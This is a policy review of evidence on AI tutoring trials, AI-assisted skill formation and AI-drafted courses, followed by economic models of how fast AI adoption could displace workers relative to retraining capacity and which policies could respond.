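Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. A lottery assigned half the math classes in each school and grade to spend two of their four weekly periods with Gemini, Google's AI model, for eight weeks. Gemini ran in a mode that mostly asks guiding questions. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion. These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95 percent range of 0.03 to 0.49. Because the AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, students learned more in about the same class time.

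Stronger students gained the most. Based on the reported estimates, students who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while those who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, a lottery chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website for practicing math, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Students who were behind in math used it during their daily remedial sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, or about 0.14 for those who took part for a full year. These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy without AI.

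Khanmigo may have added little because students rarely asked it anything. The typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a math question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

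Results were worse at the University of Maryland, where *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors in fall 2025. A lottery gave half of the instructors an AI assistant that could draw on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 standard deviations, significant only at the 10 percent level. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among first-generation students.

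The assistant itself probably can't explain a loss that large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of students with access used it. If the whole effect came through them, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37/0.15), roughly the difference between an average student and one near the bottom of the class. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering directly, so the trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. Liu and colleagues argue that any explanation must consider the wider use of AI at the university. An official assistant might, for example, have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework. With so few instructors, differences in how they taught or graded could also matter.

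### Why the results differ

Whether students used the AI, and for what, seems to explain a lot. In Sierra Leone, the teacher built Gemini into the lesson, and 69 percent of students reached the 12 hours that Google had asked for. In Tennessee, students decided whether to ask for help. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) calls this education technology's "five-percent problem", since only about one student in 20 typically uses a tool as its designers intend. Reserving time for the tool doesn't solve the problem. In two trials of an AI reading tutor described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the children working without a human helper never used the tutor during sessions set aside for it.

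The teacher's role in designing AI tools may matter too. Li and colleagues let instructors design their own tools in 55 applied science and math classes with 7,200 students at 19 universities, and randomly chose which classes started first. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches and simulated clients to interview. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range of 0.06 to 0.59. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That is plausible, but Maryland's instructors could also adjust their assistant and mostly left it alone. The instructors in Li's study also had technical help from the research team, which would be expensive to provide everywhere.

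Evidence is mixed on whether limiting what the AI will do protects learning. In an earlier trial that Oreopoulos and Low cite, high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse on later exams, but those with a version that only gave guidance did not. However, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that unrestricted access worked better for 334 university students than a version that made them read first. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates ordinary chatbots while they learned an unfamiliar topic. Their test scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. These students were older and worked under supervision, which may have kept them from copying answers.

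AI can already teach attentive students as well as a person can in some subjects. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring with an hour of human tutoring and an hour of unrelated videos. The 2,383 participants answered questions modeled on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, before and after the hour. Those with AI tutors gained about six percentage points more than those who watched the videos, and almost exactly as much as those with human tutors. The match was clear in math but not in verbal reasoning. One AI tutor that equaled the humans cost about 7 cents a session, compared with a typical $75 for a human. But students took the second test the same day, and screening removed people who made little effort.

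Displaced workers who chose a course to get a job might be more motivated than Tennessee's middle schoolers, but none of these trials enrolled such workers.

### Learning on the job

The best-known evidence that AI speeds up learning at work comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied a software company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Among 5,179 agents, it raised problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average and by 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents, according to the summary in *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn, 2026). Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience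 without it. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their advantage when it temporarily failed, so they had probably learned from its suggestions.

Later experiments have tested what people can do without the AI afterward. In the trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterward and were not significantly faster. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the engineers themselves.

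*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their scores with AI also overstated what they could do alone. An employer or college that judges people by AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate their skills.

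Some experiments found lasting benefits. Lira (2025) found that people who practiced writing with AI improved more on a test a day later than people who practiced without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that participants with less education still did modestly better just after losing access to AI, but such an immediate follow-up can't show whether they had acquired a skill. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 37 percent said they had done work with AI that was previously beyond them, though these are self-reports.

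Whether weaker skills without AI matter depends on the job. If the AI is always available, an employer may care only about what a worker can do with it, and a beginner who performs well after two months has adapted faster. But if the job is to check the AI's work, the employer is paying for the skills that people fail to learn. A skill may also stop earning extra pay if software lets anyone do the same work.

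If AI keeps beginners from developing skills, it could take years to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI use mostly capture how people apply skills they already have, and show little about whether beginners are developing new ones.

### Courses built with AI

AI can produce teaching materials quickly, but there is little evidence yet on how well people learn from them. Nguyen and colleagues used AI to draft most of a program for a new NVIDIA certificate in building AI agents, a subject with few existing courses. People planned the content and were to review it. The program has about 3,000 pages of material and 530 practice questions. A national accounting body approved a course based on this material for continuing-education credit.

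When the paper was written, three people had studied the material and passed NVIDIA's exam, and another 14 were still preparing. There was no comparison group, and people who volunteer for such an exam may already know a lot. The quality checks gave mixed results. Only five of ten chapters met the standard for building on earlier material in a sensible order, and the final expert review was not fully documented. The paper shows that a small team can prepare a course on a very new subject, but it can't show that the course works better or faster than another.

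Saving teachers' time can also hurt students. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomized trial in which teachers got an AI assistant. Their students found classes less interesting and felt less motivated. According to FutureEd, students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial also scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suggested that teachers "might be using AI as a crutch." If so, AI-written courses may work best where an experienced instructor has time to rewrite them.

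### Which delays AI could shorten

AI should speed up retraining most by helping to prepare courses and giving students individual practice. At the University of Missouri–Kansas City, approving and then teaching a one-year certificate takes 24 months. Suppose that building the curriculum takes five of the 12 months before teaching starts and AI cuts that to one, and that tutoring lets students finish in nine months instead of 12. The whole process would then take 17 months, about 30 percent less. The tutoring assumption is optimistic, because the tutor trials did not measure time saved.

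Funding rules based on course hours could cancel some of the benefit. If AI let a college teach a 160-hour course equally well in 120 hours, its students would lose their Workforce Pell Grants, which require at least 150 hours. AI could help a college draft its application for those grants, but a new course must still run for a year before it qualifies.

AI would lower the cost of teaching more than the cost of retraining. Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 per student a year, but Trade Adjustment Assistance spent more on income support than on courses, and cheaper teaching would not reduce that larger expense. Many courses also need equipment and supervised practice. An AI tutor can help a nursing student revise anatomy, but the college still has to find a hospital placement. The tutor trials mostly covered math and other academic subjects. Displaced workers in federal programs,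 however, gained most when they trained for jobs less exposed to AI, which often involve hands-on work such as nursing or driving a truck.

Employers then have to believe the graduate has the skill. In *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20. Many used AI to plan their learning and try out new skills, but they struggled to prove to clients what they had learned. Someone who learns from a chatbot gets no certificate and has no instructor to recommend them. A supervised exam could help if employers recognized it.

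Workers' time and income are the hardest limits to change. AI tutors help people who study while working because they are available in the evenings and on weekends, but they don't replace the pay that full-time students give up. By finishing a course three months sooner, a worker who used to earn $11,000 a quarter could gain up to that much in wages, over four times the average federal training voucher. A trial that measured how quickly displaced workers reach a certificate's standard, with and without an AI tutor, would therefore be more useful to them than another comparison of test scores.

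## What happens when adoption outruns retraining capacity

If AI displaces people faster than they can move into new jobs, more of them will be waiting for work and some will give up. In a November 2026 model, the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent when the same amount of automation takes about four years instead of 15. These estimates depend on retraining capacity, the number of displaced workers who can move into new jobs each year by all routes combined, which nobody has measured. Economists also disagree about whether the change will take years or decades, and a new skill may lose its value before the training has paid for itself.

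### A model of the queue

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella and the Inter-American Development Bank, built the model in *Too fast to adjust*. He keeps the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only how quickly it arrives. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, moving fastest at the halfway point and then slowing again. The share of the workforce displaced each year is

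i × κ × a × (1 − a)

where i is the share of work that AI eventually automates, κ (kappa) is the speed of adoption, and a is the fraction of eventual adoption reached so far. The product a × (1 − a) is largest when a is one half, where it equals one quarter, so displacement peaks at i × κ / 4. Going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes about 4.4/κ years.

Levy Yeyati sets i at 35 percent and compares two speeds. The table converts his percentages into numbers of people using a workforce of about 151 million, a total implied by figures in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). That is smaller than the whole labor force, partly because it leaves out the self-employed.

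| | Slow path (κ = 0.3) | Fast path (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 90 percent adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Years until displacement peaks | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Displacement at the peak, share of workforce a year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Displacement at the peak, people a year | 4.0 million | 13.2 million |
| Displaced workers who leave the labor force for good | 8% | 26% |

The main federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 program year. The slow path's peak is about 107 times that number and the fast path's about 356 times. These ratios exaggerate the shortfall, because many displaced workers find jobs without training, train with a new employer or pay for their own courses. A better comparison is with the national training drives in wartime America and in Sweden, which trained a little over 2 percent of the workforce a year. The slow path's peak would require training at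 roughly that rate, and the fast path's at nearly four times that rate.

In the model, the number of people who complete the move to a new job each year rises with the length of the queue but can't exceed a ceiling. Levy Yeyati's main scenario puts the ceiling at 2.6 percent of the workforce, the same as the slow path's peak. Judging from federal training records, the average displaced worker needs about nine and a half months to make the move when there is no queue. The average wait is about 17 months when 2.6 percent of the workforce is in the queue, and almost four years when 10 percent is.

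Workers waiting for retraining can instead leave the labor force, typically for disability benefits or early retirement. They are more likely to leave when the queue is long or when many retrained people enter the same jobs at once and push down pay. The slow and fast adoption paths each eventually displace about 48 million people, but about 3.8 million of them leave the labor force for good on the slow path, compared with 12.4 million on the fast one.

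### When speed is worth the cost

Fast adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large those benefits must be to justify the speed. He measures them as the rise in labor productivity, or output per worker, between 10 percent adoption and full adoption, minus the cost of the technology. One test counts only what people produce for the market. The other, which he calls welfare, also values the time of people who have stopped working at 58 percent of the earnings they lose.

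| Retraining capacity, share of workforce a year | Gain needed on the welfare test | Gain needed on the output test |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% (main scenario) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The required gain falls again at the lowest capacity because so many workers give up on the slow path that speed makes less difference. This drop is not a point in favor of low capacity.

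For comparison, Levy Yeyati uses three estimates of AI's productivity gain. Two are based on OECD figures, at about 4.1 and 9.4 percent, and one is based on the hours that workers report saving, at 1.4 percent. Only the 9.4 percent estimate passes the welfare test in the main scenario, and none passes the output test. But the OECD figures date from 2024, when AI was much weaker. In the model, wages are 60 percent of output and 31.5 percent of all work is still to be automated, so the wages for that work equal about 19 percent of output. To produce the 7.2 percent gain needed to pass the welfare test, AI would have to save about 38 percent of those wages after its own costs. Passing the output test would require saving about 63 percent. Savings that large are plausible if AI does a job as well as a person and keeps getting cheaper.

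So AI could be productive enough to make the fast path worthwhile by this test. But the test adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, and it gives no extra weight to displaced workers. Gains to shareholders and customers could be large enough for the fast path to pass even if millions of people who lost their jobs were worse off.

The model also shows that employers may automate too soon when they pay none of the cost that displacement imposes on other workers. Each worker displaced at the slow path's peak lengthens the queue, which costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. The same displacement five years later costs them 0.46 years.

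### How far to trust the model

The largest weakness is the ceiling on retraining, which Levy Yeyati acknowledges he did not measure. He set it equal to the slow path's peak, so the system can only just cope with slow adoption. Halving the ceiling raises permanent exit to 24 percent even on the slow path, and to 45 percent on the fast one.

The 8 percent is also an assumption, because Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the slow path would reproduce that figure from a January 2024 government survey of displaced workers. The 26 percent is the model's prediction. It relies on research which found that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits slightly reduced the chance that a long-term unemployed person would stop looking for work. Using that small response to predict what happens when a wait stretches from months to years is a large extrapolation.

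He also chose the 35 percent figure for the share of work that AI automates. If AI automates only a quarter of work, the gain needed on the welfare test falls from 7.2 to 3.8 percent, and if it automates 45 percent, the gain needed rises to 9.9 percent. The model treats automating 35 percent of work as displacing 35 percent of workers, but an employer can also let jobs disappear as people retire. With 40-year careers, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, and only about a third of those would be in the work that AI takes over, so retirement could absorb less than 1 percent of the workforce a year. That would be a real help on the slow path but a minor one on the fast path, and leaving the jobs unfilled would close them to young people.

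The model also leaves out new kinds of work, so automation never increases demand for workers elsewhere. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that three in five people working in 2018 had a kind of job that had emerged since 1940. Including new work would reduce the damage in the model, though those jobs emerged over 78 years. The model also assumes that AI never reaches the jobs displaced workers move into, which makes the damage look smaller.

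It isn't possible to tell from current data which path is closer to the truth. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in under 11 months. If every firm eventually uses it, an S-shaped curve through those two points has a speed of about 0.5 and takes about nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Displacement would then peak at 4.4 percent of the workforce a year, between the peaks of the two paths. But the model measures automated work, and a firm that uses AI for an hour or two a week has automated very little. Even the slow path starts by displacing about 1.4 million people a year, yet in the Census surveys about as many firms said AI had increased their headcount as said it had reduced it.

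### Workers who can't borrow or can't switch

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Inefficient Automation* without assuming a limit on training places. In their model, displaced workers take time to change occupation and can't borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Suppose a clerk's pay falls from $50,000 to $25,000 for three years and then recovers to $45,000. An extra $5,000 would be worth far more to the clerk during those three years than afterwards. A firm deciding when to automate ignores this, so it cuts workers' incomes too much in the years when they most need the money.

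The best policy in the simulations is a tax on investment in automation. It starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to nearly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years to complete instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

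The overall gain is only 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi estimated it at 4 percent in their 2022 working paper, so it seems to depend heavily on the details of the model. They fitted the model to changes in occupational pay since 1980, and a faster technology might justify a stronger or different policy. The small loss to new generations is a concern with AI, since young people seem to have borne most of the harm so far.

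The history of electricity and computers points to a limit on retraining that more training places and easier loans cannot remove. Adão and colleagues built a model to explain why computers took so long to shift employment. In it, older workers cannot move into the new occupations at all. If they had been able to move about as easily as workers did after 1900, the welfare loss from slow adjustment would have been about a third smaller. Good retraining for adults would therefore have helped, but most of the loss would have remained.

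In that model, young people train for the new occupations because they expect the higher pay there to last. AI could weaken that expectation, for them and for adults deciding whether to retrain.

### Skills that expire before they pay off

Retraining pays off only if the new skill keeps its value for longer than it takes to recover the cost of the training. Suppose a displaced office worker gives up two quarters of pay at $11,000 each and spends $8,000 on a course, for a total cost of $30,000. If the new job pays $12,000 a year more than the worker would otherwise have earned, the course pays for itself in two and a half years. If AI takes over the skill after two years, the worker has lost $6,000. If the skill lasts five years, the worker is $30,000 ahead.

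The $12,000 corresponds to the latest estimate of how much federal training raises the earnings of workers from AI-exposed jobs, about $3,000 a quarter. At the $1,000 a quarter estimated for the years before 2020, the same course would take seven and a half years to pay off.

Most skills lose value gradually. If the $12,000 gain shrinks steadily to nothing, the worker breaks even only if the decline takes at least five years. The gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance took about ten years to disappear. At that rate, the worker in the example would earn back twice the cost, so retraining would stop paying off only if skills went out of date about twice as fast.

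Training providers have always had to guess which skills will be in demand, and Jacobs argues in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that AI makes this harder. Truck driving, for example, is the most common new occupation among people who get federal training, but it is also on Tawil's list of jobs that could soon face steep competition from AI. ThePrint's *Why AI hasn’t triggered the predicted white-collar layoffs* (2026) argues that faster teaching doesn't remove the problem, because if AI tutors make a skill quicker and cheaper to learn, more people will rush into whichever field is short of workers, and the resulting glut of workers will be larger.

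One good reply to the moving-target argument is that the payoff from retraining depends on the difference in pay between the new job and the worker's fallback. If AI cuts pay in the new job from $50,000 to $45,000 but cuts pay in the fallback from $38,000 to $30,000, the gain from retraining rises from $12,000 to $15,000. A worker leaving an occupation that AI is taking over quickly can therefore benefit from retraining even if the new occupation isn't permanently safe.

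Second, people can learn things that stay useful longer. Experience seems to be one of them, at least early in a career. In the model that Levy Yeyati and colleagues use to explain recent changes in pay, beginners gain on balance from better AI because they learn a lot from each extra year and have few old routines to lose. The most experienced workers can lose. Someone who changes occupation at 45 may be more like a beginner, though the study did not look at career changers.

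Short courses can reduce the risk that skills go out of date before the training pays for itself. A $5,000 course that raised pay by $12,000 a year would pay for itself in five months, but short courses seldom raise pay that much. In Singapore, they raised it far less than full qualifications did. Workers may have to choose between cheap courses that add little to their pay and longer ones that could go out of date.

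### Who could cope with losing a job

The speed of adoption matters less to people who could find another good job without help. Manning and colleagues try to identify them by scoring occupations on workers' savings, age, local population density, and how easily their skills transfer to growing occupations. They then look at the quarter of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI, about 37.1 million people.

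About 26.5 million of these workers are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. The researchers worry most about the 6.1 million in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. These workers include office clerks, receptionists and medical secretaries, and about 86 percent are women. Their share of jobs is highest in smaller cities, especially college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and the Mountain West.

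The number depends on the method. In a version for a 2026 book, Manning and Aguirre covered 300 occupations instead of 356 and counted 3.3 million workers with high exposure and low capacity. Both counts use averages for whole occupations, so they miss someone like a 56-year-old network architect who has spent a career at one small firm.

A more serious limit is that the index relies mostly on evidence from local layoffs, in which related occupations elsewhere stayed healthy. If AI hit several office occupations at once, a lawyer's transferable skills would help less because the jobs they transfer to would be shrinking too. The fast path displaces 48 million people, more than all the workers in the most exposed quarter. The index is therefore a good guide to who needs help first if displacement is gradual, but it is a poor guide to how many people would cope on the fast path.

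### Years or decades

In July 2026, a group of economists warned in a short statement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The first 200 signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, and close to 2,000 people had signed within days.

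One of the organizers, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but "AI may give us only a few years." He is on leave at Anthropic, which sells AI. If he is right, the fast path applies, and a program that Congress starts designing after layoffs begin will miss the peak in layoffs. The statement is more cautious. It describes what "may" and "could" happen and doesn't mention retraining, which helps explain how people with otherwise very different views could sign it.

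The economist John Cochrane objected to asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. He added that he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. His objection is strong against taxing or redirecting a technology whose effects are unknown, but weaker against measures that cost money only if people lose their jobs.

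The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it and from the slower stage in which people and organizations adapt to them. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) test this view on software engineering, the occupation where AI is strongest and regulation is light. They argue that AI speeds up building software, but that better models alone won't remove the need for people to decide what to build and to deliver it.

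Their evidence is good against the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs as soon as it reaches some level of ability. It is less reassuring about beginners, who do much of the building and whom employers have been hiring less. Slow diffusion also doesn't necessarily make retraining easy. If adoption took 44 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, displacement in Levy Yeyati's model would still peak at 0.9 percent of the workforce, or 1.3 million people a year. Schools would have time to prepare most young people, and expanding today's programs might be enough for adults.

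Tests of AI's abilities support both sides, depending on the kind of work. In March 2026, expert judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's on 83 percent of self-contained tasks that take about seven hours. In the same month, the best system did acceptable work on only about 4 percent of a set of multi-day freelance projects. Both figures are from Tawil, and models have improved a lot since. If AI comes to do as well on the multi-day projects as on the shorter tasks, it will be much harder to argue that the change will take decades.

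Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson are less interested in predicting the pace of disruption than in changing what AI is for. In a 2026 paper on what they call pro-worker AI, they distinguish tools that replace workers from tools that make workers more productive or create new tasks for them. Acemoglu, who signed the statement, says the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan for pushing people out of meaningful work. In April, Tawil placed him among those who expect slow change, but by July he was more worried about near-term disruption, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *We are driving in the fog*.

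Steering AI in this way would reduce the need for retraining. Lowering the automated share from 35 to 25 percent cuts the slow path's peak from 2.6 to 1.9 percent of the workforce a year. But a government would have trouble telling in advance which tools to favor, because people can use the same product either way. Some ask Claude for help with a task, and others hand it the whole task.

Finally, some people expect AI to do nearly all work. Korinek has written that if we succeed in building artificial general intelligence, labor could become optional for the economy. The economist Daniel Susskind doubts that there will be enough demand to employ everyone who wants a job. In that case, the size of the training system would hardly matter because its graduates would have no jobs to fill, and the important question would be how people without wages get an income. Training would still have some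 use during the transition, since AI will probably take longer to replace nurses and electricians than office staff.

### Slowing adoption, adding capacity or insuring income

Governments already influence the pace of automation. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea has reduced tax credits for automation, Nevada taxes autonomous vehicles, and the American tax system favors automation over labor. Removing that advantage would be a modest first step, and it makes sense even if AI does not cause mass displacement. A charge on layoffs that rose when many people were already looking for work would more closely match the cost that Levy Yeyati identifies, though it could also make employers reluctant to hire. Current U.S. federal policy, however, is to speed up AI, partly to compete with China.

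In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling retraining capacity cuts the gain needed to justify the fast path from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, low enough that the fast path passes the welfare test even under the lower OECD estimate. The extra capacity has to be in place early. If capacity grew 5 percent a year from the start, it would be only about 12 percent larger when displacement peaked on the fast path, and the required gain would fall only to 6.5 percent.

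Project QUEST, the Texas health care program, spends $14,400 per person. At that rate, training 4 million people a year would cost about $57 billion, more than 100 times what the government now spends on training vouchers. Some cheaper measures could add capacity without new buildings. One is to move more training online, since Jacobs reports that almost 80 percent of federally funded training takes place entirely in person and only 7 percent entirely online. Germany pays to retrain people while they still have jobs, which keeps them out of the queue, and Swedish job-security councils start helping workers soon after a dismissal. The most important thing to measure is whether training places can grow quickly without a fall in quality, because the model's results depend on it.

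Replacing lost income directly is simpler to organize but expensive at scale. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 per displaced worker would help those workers as much as the automation tax in their model. Paying that to the 48 million people in Levy Yeyati's scenario would cost nearly $1 trillion over the transition. Wage insurance, which paid for itself among older workers hurt by trade, would cost much less, but it helps only people who find another job.

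Tawil recommends collecting better data and testing wage insurance and practical training now, because these would be useful whichever forecast is right. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) also argues that uncertainty about the pace of change does not justify delay. Wage insurance fits this reasoning best because it costs little if few people lose their jobs and expands automatically if many do, whereas a training center costs much the same whether or not students arrive. But it does nothing for a 22-year-old who never got a first job, because there is no previous wage to insure. ThePrint's article suggests redesigning it for people early in their careers and rewarding firms that keep junior jobs in which people learn, but nobody has yet tested either idea on workers affected by AI.
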